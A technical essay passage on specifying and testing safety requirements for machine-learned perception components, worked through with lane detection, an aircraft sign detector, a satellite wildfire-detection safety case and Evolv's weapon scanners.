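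Meeting these two figures does not guarantee that a model stays within the limit they come from, because the error rate also depends on the share of frames that contain a marking. If 90% of frames contain one, a model with a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.996 meets both requirements, yet it is wrong in about 7.5% of frames, nearly three times the limit. A model with a recall of 0.99 and a precision of 0.985 fails the precision requirement, although it is wrong in only 2.3% of frames. A recall of 0.910 keeps the errors below 2.7% only if no more than 30% of frames contain a marking, which would be unusual for a highway.

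A last requirement limits the mean squared error in the position of detected markings to 0.66 metres, but a squared error is in square metres. A limit of 0.66 square metres would permit a typical error of 0.81 metres, more than the 0.66 metres the requirement is meant to enforce.

The derivation in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) is easier to check. Pai's example is a component that looks for no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis and warns the crew. It must not fail to confirm a sign in more than 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. It receives 12 images of each sign and must detect the sign in at least six to confirm it. If each image has an independent 10% chance of a miss, the chance of seven or more misses is about 0.5 in 10,000, which is within the limit. Pai therefore requires a detection rate of at least 0.9 per image.

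Pai admits that successive images are not independent either. If the component missed one sign in ten in all 12 of that sign's images and detected the other signs in every image, its detection rate per image would still be 0.9, but it would fail to confirm 10% of signs, 500 times the allowed share. Pai's answer is to assume independence only when setting the requirements, and to verify the component on real image sequences against both the rate per image and the limit for whole signs. The lane detector needs the same precaution, but testing alone cannot provide it, because showing a failure rate below 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95% confidence would take about 640 million hours of driving without a failure.

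### Boundaries from instruments, people and confidence scores

A requirement that avoids the word "visible" still needs a boundary between covered and excluded cases. The simplest is a physical measurement, such as distance or light level, because two testers with the same instruments will get nearly the same answer. *OpenODD*, a language for operating conditions proposed by ASAM, a standards association of carmakers and suppliers, requires measurable conditions with binary boundaries, so that a situation is either inside or outside them. This also makes it easier to program the car to detect when it is leaving its operating conditions. But the easiest quantity to measure may have little to do with the misses. In the IIHS tests, the Honda CR-V did not brake for reflective strips at any level of road lighting, so a boundary in lux would not have predicted those misses.

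*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses human judgement instead, on the principle that a change to an image should not affect the component's decision if it does not affect a person's. About 2,000 people took part in experiments on recognising cars in images altered in eight ways, including frost, blur and changes in brightness. The researchers scored each alteration from 0 (no visible loss of quality) towards 1, and estimated the range of scores within which people performed as well as they did on unaltered images. The resulting requirement for frost is that the component's accuracy must not fall at scores of 0.84 or less.

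A boundary of this kind stops developers from excluding a case just because their model does badly on it. People easily see a pedestrian wearing reflective strips, so the case would stay covered and the CR-V would fail. But Hu and colleagues' requirement is relative, so a model that recognises half the cars in clean images can meet it by recognising half of them in frosty ones. The text therefore needs a minimum rate as well. The score also compares each altered image with its clean original, which is available when a tester adds artificial frost but not when a camera takes a picture on an icy morning.

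The component gives a confidence score with every detection. According to *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022), these scores are reliable if, for example, about 80% of the detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. Engineers can use reliable scores for the behaviour at the boundary, such as slowing the car when the scores drop, but they should not use them to decide which cases are covered. A pedestrian whom the model overlooked may have no score at all, so if only cases with a score above 0.8 count, the test leaves out the worst misses, just as it does when the requirement relies on the word "visible".

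### Partial specification

The first section described a compromise in which examples define most of "pedestrian" and written rules cover what people can state. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, set out the kinds of rule that are possible. Their general form has a precondition on the input I and a postcondition on the output F(I) that the component gives for it:

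for every input I: pre(I) ⇒ post(I, F(I))

The arrow means that the postcondition must hold whenever the precondition does. If both are "the component detected a pedestrian in I", the formula is true of every component, including one that never detects anything. This is the formal version of the mistake with "visible".

Salay and Czarnecki distinguish sufficient from necessary conditions for answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether an image contains a pedestrian. A sufficient condition identifies objects that are almost certainly pedestrians, such as a standing figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, all properly connected. A necessary condition rules objects out. For example, a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall, so anything taller is almost certainly something else. They also add invariants, which are changes that must not alter the answer, such as moving the figure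 to another part of the image or covering the scene with snow.

A sufficient condition can describe a core set of cases where any miss is an error, and a necessary condition can be used to identify some false alarms. But a sufficient condition does not define the whole class. If a requirement for detecting people covered only standing figures with two arms and two legs, it would exclude a person in a wheelchair merely because the rule was easy to write.

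Salay and Czarnecki also describe a grounding problem. To check for two legs in an array of pixels, a program needs a definition of a leg, and nobody can fully specify that either. They suggest representing the body as a wire frame, which a person can understand and a program can match against an image. These programs still learn partly from examples, though. The problem is milder when people do the checking, because they can count legs themselves.

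### Inputs inside, outside and on the edge

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) classifies inputs by where they lie relative to the stated operating conditions. In its example, a learned component supports take-off at speeds up to Mach 0.4 and at altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet. The model inside the component covers a narrower range, starting at sea level, because there is too little data on take-offs from airports below that. The rest of the component must handle those take-offs in some other way. The examples in the table apply to the model.

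| Category | Meaning | Example input |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the limits | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination that can occur | Mach 0.4 at sea level |
| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination that does not occur | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways |
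| Outlier | Outside the limits | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 feet |
| Inlier | Inside the limits only because of an error in the data | The same outlier, wrongly scaled to 2,000 feet |
| Novelty | Inside the limits only because they omit a parameter that matters | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet, in warmer air than in the training data |

The covered cases are nominal inputs, edge cases and feasible corner cases, and the model must behave correctly on all of them. Outliers need a limitation of use and a rule for handling any that still occur. Range checks cannot catch inliers, so Kaakai and colleagues suggest comparing inputs with measurements from an independent source.

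Nobody can write a novelty into the requirement in advance, because it involves a parameter nobody has thought of. Kaakai and colleagues point out that a check during operation may miss it for the same reason. Before anyone tested reflective clothing, a pedestrian wearing reflective strips was a novelty. The distance, lighting and weather were all within the limits, but clothing was not one of the listed parameters.

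The limits can also be too narrow for real use. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so the requirement must either exclude them or raise the limit to Mach 0.5, which requires supporting data.

No list of conditions is exhaustive, as ASAM concedes. A description can be complete only relative to an agreed list, with every item marked as inside or outside the limits. The requirement should therefore also specify how to treat conditions it does not mention. A permissive description includes unlisted conditions, and a restrictive one excludes them. Jaywalkers were inside Uber's limits only on a permissive reading. The restrictive reading is more cautious for a learned component, because its evidence comes only from the conditions in its data.

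### How fine the classes should be

Each class in the requirement needs its own evidence, so broad classes require fewer tests. But in a broad class, poor performance on a subgroup can go unnoticed. Broad exclusions can also leave out too much. The invented exclusion for reflective clothing, for example, may exempt the system from detecting people in ordinary warning vests. Narrower classes avoid both problems but require more 59-case tests.

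The cost rises further if the developers want to measure a rate precisely. Pai uses a formula for the number of independent samples, n, that keeps the measured error rate within a tolerance ε of the true one, except with a probability of at most δ:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / 2ε²

For a tolerance of 0.012 and a probability of 0.001, the formula gives 26,393 images per class. Ten classes would therefore need more than 260,000 images, and halving the tolerance would quadruple that number. Pai notes that the formula is pessimistic because it assumes nothing about how the data are distributed, and that other methods can give smaller samples if their assumptions hold.

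The lane study limits the growth by adding conditions one at a time. It starts with a single set, such as a highway in sunshine, and adds others that differ from it in at least one respect, such as rain. Shahbeigi and colleagues include a condition only if it affects the component. Road surface quality affects lane detection, for instance, but air temperature may not. They record the conditions they leave out so that a reviewer can question the choice. Such choices can be wrong. In the aviation example, the missing parameter that causes the novelty is air temperature.

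A reasonable rule is to split a class when tests show different detection rates within it, or when some misses would have worse consequences than others. Missing a pedestrian on the pavement may be harmless, while missing one in the car's path can be fatal, so a single rate for both would be hard to interpret even if the component detected them equally well.

Very fine exclusions also let a developer cheat, even unintentionally. The developer could exclude each miss with a narrow but measurable description, such as "a man with a green umbrella beside a parked bus", until the detection rate on the remaining test cases reached 100%. As with the weak clusters, the remedy is to measure the rates on new cases.

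## A worked example: a satellite that reports wildfires

In *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (2023), Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues published what they believe is the first fully developed safety case for a learned component, which looks for wildfires in satellite images. The University of York wrote the safety case with Craft Prospect, a space company in Glasgow, following the stages of AMLAS, York's own method. The paper includes the hazards, requirements, excluded conditions and test failures, so a reader can follow one requirement from the first hazard to the final limitation of use and see where its meaning changed.

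### Two hazards and four system requirements

The design has eight small satellites, each with a camera that records visible and infrared light. A full image is 20.4 megabytes, so a satellite could send only about 30 in an eight-minute pass over the ground station. To avoid the delay of sending full images, the learned component finds the fires on board. The satellite then sends a 5-kilobyte alert with the place and time of each fire. Sending 30 alerts takes 0.12 seconds. The fire service decides how to respond. The first region Hawkins and colleagues considered was Oregon.

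They identified two hazards: the emergency services miss a fire, or they go to one that does not exist. They then wrote four requirements for the whole system. It must locate an active wildfire to within 200 metres, inform the emergency services within three hours of the fire starting, identify 95% of active wildfires, and raise no more false alarms than the current service.

That service is FIRMS, NASA's Fire Information for Resource Management System, which uses satellites with much coarser images. The 95% comes from FIRMS missing about 5% of fires. FIRMS reports around 5,000 fires a month in the United States, of which about 52 are false, so the limit on false alarms became 52 a month. The three-hour limit depends mostly on how often a satellite passes and how fast the alert travels, so Hawkins and colleagues did not allocate it to the learned component.

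### Three versions of "95% of fires"

In the paper, the system must identify 95% of "all active wildfires acquired by the satellite instrument". This wording excludes any fire that no satellite photographed. *Defining understanding requirements*, York's web guidance from the ACTIONS demonstrator project, covers the same system but uses the phrase "all visible active fires".

"Visible" presumably excludes fires under cloud or thick smoke, but, as in the lane-keeping example, nobody has specified who decides what is visible. Changing "wildfires" to "fires" broadens the requirement to include a farmer's controlled burn. The developers wanted to alert the emergency services only to uncontrolled fires, but according to the ACTIONS demonstrator project's *Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)*, they accepted that the model cannot tell the difference. They designed the system to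 send a compressed image with each alert so that an expert on the ground can judge whether the fire is controlled.

The third version is the requirement on the model. For 95% of real fires, the model must recognise that a frame (one camera image) contains a fire meeting the "Schroeder conditions", a set of published rules about pixel brightness. These rules are clearly better than "visible" because a tester can apply them without running the component.

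The sentence still has two possible meanings. Suppose 80% of real fires satisfy the conditions. If the 95% is a fraction of all real fires, no component can meet the requirement. If it is a fraction of only the fires that satisfy the conditions, a component can meet it while detecting just 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of all fires. Judging each frame as a whole adds another problem, because a component that finds only one of three fires in a frame is still correct that the frame contains a fire.

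Three other requirements apply to the model. No part of the area it marks may lie six pixels or more outside the real fire. It may report a fire in a fire-free frame at most 52 times a month. It must also meet all these limits across the conditions listed in a table. The six pixels stand for 180 metres, which is correct only if each pixel is 30 metres wide, but the paper gives the camera's finest resolution as 10 metres. Stating the limit in metres would make it independent of pixel size.

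### The Schroeder conditions

The conditions come from Schroeder, Oliva and colleagues (2016), in *Active fire detection using Landsat-8/OLI data*, who wrote them for Landsat-8, a US satellite with 30-metre pixels. The rules compare a pixel's reflectance, ρ, in different channels. Reflectance is roughly the pixel's brightness relative to the sunlight falling on it. Channel 7 records short-wave infrared light, which flames emit strongly. Channel 5 records near-infrared light, which responds little to fire. On ground that is not burning, the two channels tend to rise and fall together, so a pixel that is far brighter in channel 7 probably contains a fire. By day, the first rule accepts a pixel as fire if

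ρ₇ / ρ₅ > 2.5 and ρ₇ − ρ₅ > 0.3 and ρ₇ > 0.5

A second rule covers very intense fires, which can exceed the sensor's range so far that channel 7 records a falsely low number. The rule therefore looks for a pixel that is very bright in channel 6 (above 0.8) and dark in channel 1 (below 0.2), with either channel 5 above 0.4 or channel 7 below 0.1.

A third rule handles weaker signals. A pixel becomes a candidate if ρ₇ / ρ₅ is above 1.8 and ρ₇ − ρ₅ is above 0.17. The program then compares it with the surrounding square of 61 by 61 pixels, about 1.8 kilometres across, leaving out water and pixels already accepted as fire. The candidate's ratio must exceed the local average by the larger of three standard deviations and 0.8. Its channel 7 reflectance must exceed the local average by the larger of three standard deviations and 0.08, and must also be more than 1.6 times its channel 6 reflectance.

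Suppose a pixel has ρ₅ = 0.25 and ρ₇ = 0.48. Its ratio, 1.92, is too low for the first rule, but the pixel is a candidate under the third. If the surrounding pixels have an average ratio of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the pixel needs a ratio above 1.7, so it passes. If the surrounding average is 1.2, it needs a ratio above 2.0 and fails. The same fire can therefore be a covered case in one place and an excluded case in another. It can also stop being a covered case when a cloud covers it, because the rules apply to the light that reaches the satellite.

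Schroeder and colleagues tested how small a fire the rules can detect by adding simulated fires of varying area and temperature to real images from 12 places. By day, the rules had a better than even chance of detecting about 4 square metres of wood burning at 950 kelvin (roughly 680°C). This estimate is a best case, with no smoke or cloud. It is supported by two test burns that the rules detected, one of 11 by 13 metres in Germany and one of 3 by 10 metres in Brazil.

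The rules' known weakness is that they mistake hot or shiny buildings for fires. In one scene from eastern China, the rules marked 179 pixels as possible fires. Schroeder and colleagues then compared the scene with earlier images of it, because vegetation burns out within days while a steel mill or a bright roof stays. This check removed 153 pixels. Nine of the remaining 26 were also on factories or other urban structures, so the false-alarm share was 34.6%. Over all 13 scenes the share was 0.2%, because most had large fires and few factories.

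### What the table of conditions includes

Hawkins and colleagues list temperate rainforest, farmland, grassland, industrial land and urban land as covered, and exclude desert and sea. They also exclude fires smaller than 30 by 30 metres and divide larger ones into three sizes, with boundaries at 60 by 60 and 90 by 90 metres. They exclude fires too weak to satisfy the Schroeder conditions and include two levels of stronger fire. They include all four seasons and five levels of cloud, from a clear sky to more than 80% cover. The covered times of day are 7 to 9 in the morning, noon to 2, and 4 to 6 in the afternoon, with night excluded.

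Some of these choices are hard to justify by what the component can detect. The ACTIONS demonstrator project assumes that the satellites never operate in darkness because they are in a sun-synchronous orbit, which passes over each place at the same local time. But Landsat-8 is in the same kind of orbit, and Schroeder and colleagues ran their rules on its night images. Fires were easier to find without reflected sunlight, and as little as 1 square metre of burning wood could be enough to detect. Excluding night is therefore a choice about how to operate the satellites. It means that a fire that starts at 8 in the evening cannot produce an alert until the next morning, so the system will miss its three-hour limit however good the component is.

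The size limit of 30 by 30 metres is a natural choice because it is exactly one Landsat pixel, but a fire can be detectable without filling a pixel, as the burn in Brazil showed. Although the requirement includes heavy cloud, it covers only the fires that show through gaps, because a fire under thick cloud will not satisfy the Schroeder conditions.

The table also has a gap from 9 to noon, hours it neither covers nor excludes. Landsat-8, which supplied the training images, crosses the equator at about 10 in the morning, so the training data probably come from those hours and contain nothing from the three periods in the table.

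The number of covered combinations is the product of the covered land types, sizes, intensities, cloud levels, times and seasons:

5 × 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 1,800

The requirement is 95% detection across the whole range. Testing for that rate takes 59 fires per combination, so testing every combination separately would take 106,200 fires.

### Tests on 1,000 tiles

The developers first tested the model on 1,000 tiles (small squares of Landsat-8 images). They compared the pixels the model marked as fire with the correct ones and found 8 misses and no false alarms. They concluded that the model had identified 99.2% of visible active fires.

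The calculation divides the misses by the total number of tiles, but it should divide them by the number of tiles that contained a fire. If half the tiles contained a fire, 8 misses would mean a detection rate of 98.4%. The rate was above 95% if more than 160 tiles contained a fire, which is likely, so the mistake probably does not change the result.

The definition of a false alarm matters more, because the model could have marked fairly large false fires and still been counted as having no false alarms. Hawkins and colleagues counted a false alarm only when the overlap score for the fire-free pixels fell below 0.99. This score is the number of pixels that both the model and the labels mark as fire-free, divided by the number that either marks as fire-free. In a tile without any fire, the model could mark 23 of the 2,304 pixels (48 × 48) as burning and still score 2,281 / 2,304, or just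 over 0.99. Those 23 pixels cover about 2 hectares, more than twice the area at which a real fire counts as "large".

The labels are a deeper problem. The tiles came from *A Large-Scale Dataset for Active Fire Detection/Segmentation (Landsat-8)* (2020), which contains images of South America from 2018. A program marked the fires in them using the Schroeder conditions, and no person corrected the marks. The same rules therefore defined the fires the model must detect and supplied the labels for both training and testing. A rate of 99.2% shows that the model reproduces the rules' results well, but it is weaker evidence that the model finds fires. The test does not penalize the model for missing a fire that the program also missed, or for reporting a factory roof that the program marked as a fire.

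*Land8Fire* (2025), a newer collection of Landsat-8 images in which people marked the fires, makes the same criticism of much work in this field. Results can be rather different when models are tested against human labels. *Active Fire Detection in Landsat-8 Imagery* (2021), a later paper by the researchers who made the South American dataset, describes networks trained to imitate the Schroeder conditions and two other sets of rules. Against masks drawn by people, the best combination of networks had a recall of 92.4% and a precision of 87.2%. These figures come from other networks and other images, so they are not estimates for York's model, but they are a reason to doubt that it would still reach 99.2% against human labels.

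The test tiles may not have been fully independent of the training tiles either. Each tile overlaps its neighbours by half, so most pixels appear in four tiles. The ACTIONS demonstrator project describes the test set as independent of the training data, but neither the project nor the dataset's creators explain how the developers kept test tiles from overlapping training tiles. If they did not, the model may have trained on some of the fires it was tested on.

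### The urban images

A team from another organisation then collected harder images. The team chose New Zealand for temperate rainforest, North Dakota for farmland, the Canadian prairie for grassland, southern New England for industrial land and Greater Tokyo for urban land. They looked for images with no fire, a small fire or a large fire, and with no cloud, a little cloud or a lot of cloud. The developers did not know which images contained fires.

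None of the urban images met the requirements, because the model reported many false fires in every one. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that the model is not suitable for urban areas and that the safety case should state this as a limitation of use. Only one non-urban image failed, because the model marked the fire in the wrong position. The cause of that error was still unclear when the paper appeared.

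The verification stage worked well here, since an independent team found a serious weakness that the internal test on 1,000 tiles had missed. But the developers could have predicted it, because Schroeder and colleagues had reported the false alarms on factories seven years earlier, in the paper that defines the covered cases. Hawkins and colleagues themselves warn that the training labels may mark intense urban heat as fire. A model trained on such labels will learn to report hot buildings, and a test against the same labels will count those reports as correct. This is probably why the internal test found no false alarms.

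The limitation is also hard to apply as written. In both the paper and the web guidance, the table of conditions still includes urban land, so an engineer who reads only the table will think the requirement covers cities. Nobody has defined "urban" either. Results from Tokyo, the world's most populous metropolitan area, are a poor basis for predicting how the system will perform in a small town in Oregon. The boundary matters most where houses meet forest, because wildfires there endanger life and property. If a fire service takes "urban" to include every street at the edge of a forest, it loses the alerts it most needs. A boundary based on building density, with tests on both sides, would be much easier to use.

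These images covered a small part of the table. The team's land types, fire sizes and cloud levels make at most 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 combinations, including those without a fire, whereas the requirement has 1,800. Although one image can contain several fires, the number of independent fires per combination must have been far below 59.

The choice of fire sizes is stranger. The team tested the model on small fires, less than 30 metres in their longest dimension, and large ones, more than 100 metres. The requirement excludes the small fires and covers three larger sizes, of which the team tested only the largest. The results outside the cities suggest that the model can find some fires below the size limit, which agrees with the test burns, but they provide no evidence about the two covered sizes between 30 and 100 metres.

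### 921 detections over Oregon

For the last test, Hawkins and colleagues ran the model on the kind of hardware that would fly and simulated a pass over Oregon using real Landsat-8 images. The model reported 921 separate fires. They had hoped to check these against FIRMS, but its satellites had photographed the area at a different time, and a fire can move or go out in between. Instead they inspected the images by eye. Active fire appears bright blue in the infrared channels they used, but many pixels were a darker or duller blue that might or might not be fire, so they counted the errors in three ways.

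| Treatment of ambiguous pixels | Missed fires | False fires |
|---|---|---|
| Generous to the model | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 |
| Critical | 7 | 96 |

The generous count included small, isolated patches of bright or middling blue as real fires. The moderate count excluded small bright patches as false if the area looked built up, and the critical count also excluded isolated patches of middling blue. Reporting all three is useful because it shows how much the result depends on the person judging the images. The conclusion about missed fires holds in every row. Even on the critical count, the model found 825 of 832 fires, or 99%. However, the people judging it used the same infrared images as the model, so neither could detect a fire that the camera did not record. The 921 detections also probably came from far fewer separate fires, since a large wildfire can appear as many patches in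 an image with 30-metre pixels.

The conclusion about false alarms is much weaker. Hawkins and colleagues report that the critical count narrowly exceeded the limit of 52 a month and that the other two counts stayed within it. But 27 false fires came from a single pass. Two such passes would produce 54, which is over the limit, and eight satellites would make many passes in a month.

The limit is also too loose, because 52 is the monthly figure for the whole United States. Oregon has about 2.6% of the country's area, and that share of 52 is between one and two false alarms a month. Area may be an unfair basis, though, because Oregon has more wildfires than most states. Comparing the percentage of reports that are false avoids this problem. For FIRMS it is about 1%, or 52 in 5,000. At that rate, 9 of the model's 921 reports could have been false. The moderate count was 27, three times as many,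 so the model meets the FIRMS standard only if the generous count is right.

Finally, the requirement and the test count different things. The requirement limits the number of frames containing no fire in which the model reports one. A false report in a frame that also contains a real fire does not count, although it could still send a fire crew to the wrong valley. The test counted every false report separately, which is more useful, and the requirement should do the same.

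### An improved requirement

The following version follows the structure of the pedestrian example in the previous section. Its numbers come from the York project and the test burns where possible, but they would need testing before anyone relied on them.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Covered cases | In images of Oregon taken between 9 and noon, the component shall detect at least 95% of active fires that measure at least 30 by 30 metres, have at least 30 square metres burning at 600°C or more, and have no cloud between them and the satellite. This rate applies separately to each of three fire sizes on temperate rainforest, farmland, grassland and industrial land. |
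| Location | The reported position shall be within 180 metres of the fire. |
| False alarms | In each calendar month, no more than 1% of the fires reported in Oregon shall be false. Each reported fire counts separately. A controlled burn counts as a real fire. |
| Reference | Records from ground crews, aircraft or a finer sensor, made within 15 minutes of the image, shall decide whether a fire was real. The Schroeder conditions shall not decide this. |
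| Excluded cases | This requirement promises no detection of smaller or cooler fires, fires under cloud, fires outside the stated hours, or fires on urban land, desert or sea. |
| Limitation of use | The fire service shall not rely on the system in urban areas, defined by a map of building density, or use it anywhere to declare an area free of fire. |
| Behaviour at the boundary | After every pass, the system shall send a map of the ground it photographed, with cloud and excluded land marked as "no result". |

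The main change is that the covered cases now depend on the fire and the sky instead of the pixels, so somebody on the ground can measure them. The temperature and burning area replace the exclusion of fires below the Schroeder conditions. They match the test burn in Brazil, which covered 30 square metres at about 600°C. That burn was only one success, achieved by the rules rather than York's model, so the developers would have to test many more fires near this limit.

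The narrower text also makes the tests affordable, because they need 708 fires instead of 106,200. Four land types and three sizes make 12 classes, with 59 fires in each. The developers would sample seasons and amounts of partial cloud as they occur. They could then no longer claim that the rate holds in every combination, but the original tests did not support that claim either. Even 708 fires with independent records would be expensive, because such records are scarce. Controlled burns are the best source, since the crew knows where and when each fire burned and can measure it as the satellite passes.

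### What silence means

A fire service will often receive no alert for an area and needs to know what it can conclude from that. Under the original requirement, this is very hard to work out, because the satellite may have found nothing, it may not have passed over, or cloud may have covered the ground. The map in the last row of the improved version distinguishes these cases.

Suppose a caller reports smoke, and the dispatcher thinks there is a 10% chance of a fire. A satellite photographed the place a few minutes ago under a clear morning sky and sent no alert. If any fire there would have been a covered case, a component with a 95% detection rate would miss it 5% of the time. Ignoring false alarms, the chance of a fire falls to

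0.10 × 0.05 / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90) = 0.6%

But a fire that somebody has only just noticed may well be smaller than 30 by 30 metres. If half of the possible fires are too small for the requirement to cover, and the component misses all of those, the chance that it reports nothing during a fire rises from 5% to 52.5%. The chance of a fire when it reports nothing is then 5.5%, about ten times higher than before. If cloud hid the place, the lack of a report is no evidence, and the chance stays at 10%.

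The fire service could therefore conclude from the lack of a report that a large, hot fire was probably not burning in a clear area when the image was taken. It could not rule out a small fire or one under cloud, and it would know nothing about a fire that started after the satellite had passed. A 5.5% chance is probably still high enough to justify sending a crew to look at the smoke.

### FireSat and the size limit

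Newer satellites may detect the smallest fires more often. Muon Space is building FireSat, a planned group of satellites designed for wildfires, for the non-profit Earth Fire Alliance. A test satellite went into orbit in March 2025. By that summer it had photographed a small roadside fire in Oregon that other satellites observing the region had not detected, according to Muon Space (2026). The first three operational satellites followed on 7 July 2026. Muon Space claims they can detect fires as small as 5 by 5 metres. ABC7 San Francisco's *'Game-changing' satellites launch from CA to detect and track wildfires* (2026) compares the smallest detectable fire to a two-car garage.

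A fire of 5 by 5 metres has one thirty-sixth of the area of York's size limit. Part of this gain comes from the limit Hawkins and colleagues chose, since Landsat-8 had already recorded a burn of 3 by 10 metres, which is only slightly larger. The more important difference is how often the satellites pass. Landsat-8 returns to the same place every 16 days, so a fire has often grown or gone out by the time it is photographed. The three FireSat satellites should pass over every fire-prone region at least twice a day, and Muon Space and the Earth Fire Alliance are aiming for hourly passes by 2029. Two passes a day would not meet York's three-hour limit, because even if they were evenly spaced, a fire could burn for nearly 12 hours before the next one.

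A buyer cannot copy the claim of 5 by 5 metres straight into a requirement, because Muon Space's announcement gives no detection rate for fires of that size, and no temperature or land type. One success in Oregon, which the company chose to publicise, is very little evidence of a rate. By the reasoning of the 59-case test, even a single success in a planned test would support only the claim that the rate is at least 5%. Muon Space also claims that the satellites detect fires through smoke and clouds. The claim about smoke is plausible, because Schroeder and colleagues found that fairly dry smoke had no noticeable effect on their infrared channels. But they also found that a thick cloud above a large Californian fire affected the results from several satellites, so a buyer should ask how thick a cloud the claim includes.

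Operational results should follow soon. Earth Fire Alliance and Deepfire (2026) are building the service that delivers the data to fire agencies. They expected the first data later in 2026, twice a day for six fire-prone parts of the world. Better reference data for small fires are also appearing. *Scale-based Approach for Active Wildfire Segmentation on Satellite Imagery* (2026) splits the Land8Fire images by fire size, so researchers can test a model on small fires separately.

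York's system requirement allows no more false alarms than the "current fire alert service", but that service is changing too. NASA has added fire detections from Landsat's 30-metre images to FIRMS for the contiguous United States and most of Canada and Mexico, so the detections it reports are no longer the ones Hawkins and colleagues used to calculate 52 a month. A requirement that refers to another service should therefore give the version and date of the figures it uses.

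## Calculating the cost in missed cases and false alarms

The improved wildfire requirement promises to detect 95% of large, hot fires under a clear sky. A fire service that relies on it also needs to know what fraction of all its fires the system will detect. This depends on the covered share, which is the fraction of all real cases met in use that are covered cases:

overall detection rate = covered share × detection rate for covered cases + excluded share × detection rate for excluded cases

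The two shares add up to 100%. Suppose a region has 1,000 fires a year, of which 600 are covered cases. A component that only just meets its requirement detects 95% of those, or 570. The requirement promises nothing for the other 400, so the guaranteed rate is

0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0 = 57%

The developer can still truthfully say that the component meets its requirement at 95%. A fire chief who hears only that figure will expect the system to miss about 50 fires a year, when it could miss 430.

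The component may detect more fires than the requirement guarantees. If it also detects 30% of the excluded fires, the overall detection rate is 69%. But the next retraining could lower that 30% without breaching the requirement.

Raising the detection rate for covered cases from 95% to 99% would add 24 detections a year. Extending the requirement to 100 of the excluded fires, at a 95% detection rate, would guarantee 95 more. Even perfect detection of the covered cases would guarantee detection of only 60% of all fires, so anyone who needs more has to extend the requirement or find a good enough fallback for the excluded cases.

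### Mistakes about the covered share

Somebody usually has to estimate the covered share from a sample. Suppose an engineer takes 200 fires at random from fire service records and finds that 120 are covered cases. The estimate is 60%, with a standard error of

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200) = 0.035

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 53% to 67%. The guaranteed overall rate is therefore between 51% and 63%.

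A biased sample can distort the estimates more than a small sample can. If the engineer took the fires from the component's own log, which omits every fire the component missed, the sample would contain 570 covered fires and, at a detection rate of 30%, 120 excluded ones. The covered share would appear to be 83% and the guaranteed rate 78%.

The covered share can also change while the component stays the same. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 fires start in summer, when 65% are covered, and 200 start in winter, when cloud reduces the covered share to 40%. The covered share for the whole year is still 60%, but the guaranteed rate is 62% in summer and 38% in winter. If half the fires started in winter, the guaranteed rate for the whole year would fall to 50%.

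### Weighing cases by harm

The formula counts every fire equally, although some do far more damage than others. An engineer can account for this by replacing each share of the cases with a share of the damage. Suppose each excluded fire does five times as much damage as a covered one. The 600 covered fires then do 600 units of damage and the 400 excluded ones do 2,000, so the covered share of the damage is 23%. The requirement guarantees detection of fires that do only 22% of the damage. If each covered fire instead did five times as much damage as an excluded one, the guaranteed share would be 84%.

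The weights should represent the damage that detection could prevent. A fire smaller than 30 by 30 metres has done little damage by the time the satellite passes, but it may be the easiest to put out, so giving small fires a low weight would be a mistake. These weights involve a lot of guesswork, and a developer could choose them to make an exclusion look harmless, so the unweighted count should appear next to the weighted figure.

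### Evolv's promise to detect all weapons

Developers can instead promise to detect everything. Evolv Technology, a Massachusetts company, sells walk-through scanners called Express to schools, stadiums and hospitals. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused it of deceptively advertising that Express would detect all weapons and ignore harmless personal items. In terms of the formula, Evolv was claiming a covered share of 100%.

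On 31 October 2022, a student at Proctor High School in Utica, New York, walked through an Evolv scanner with a hunting knife in his backpack and then stabbed another student. The knife was seven inches long according to the FTC and more than nine according to the BBC's *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives*. The FTC alleges that school officials then raised the scanners' sensitivity, which led to a 50% false alarm rate.

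The order of events is uncertain. The Intercept's *AI Tries (and Fails) to Detect Weapons in Schools* (2023) places the advice to use the highest sensitivity earlier that month, after a police officer had twice carried his service revolver through a scanner without setting off the alarm. If the school had followed that advice by 31 October, the scanner missed the knife even at its highest sensitivity.

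FTC commissioner Ferguson (2024) explains in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the Express scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of hidden objects. A laptop or a ring binder can resemble a weapon in these respects. At a higher sensitivity, objects that resemble weapons less closely can set off the alarm, so the scanner catches more knives but also stops more students with laptops.

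The FTC's announcement does not specify whether the 50% is the fraction of people without weapons who set off the alarm or the fraction of alarms that were false. The first meaning is much more likely. Brian Nolan, Utica's acting superintendent at the time, said in Spectrum News 13's *Proctor High School increases security following stabbing incident* (2022) that the extra alarms slowed entry because staff had to check students with a hand-held detector and look through their bags. Evolv's *New Safety Protocols Cascade Niagara Falls City School District* uses "false alarm rate" in the first sense, since a 50% rate from hand-held detectors meant searching half of all students every day. If only half of alarms were false, that would be a remarkably good result. One Maryland school district had 250 false alarms for every real weapon, according to The Intercept, so 99.6% of its alarms were false.

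False alarms can be a small share of scans and still be most of the alarms. In a New York subway trial, scanners raised 118 false alarms in 2,749 scans, and police recovered 12 knives and no guns, according to the EFF, a digital rights group. False alarms were 4.3% of scans and, if scanner alarms led to all 12 knives, 91% of alarms.

### Searches in a school of 1,000

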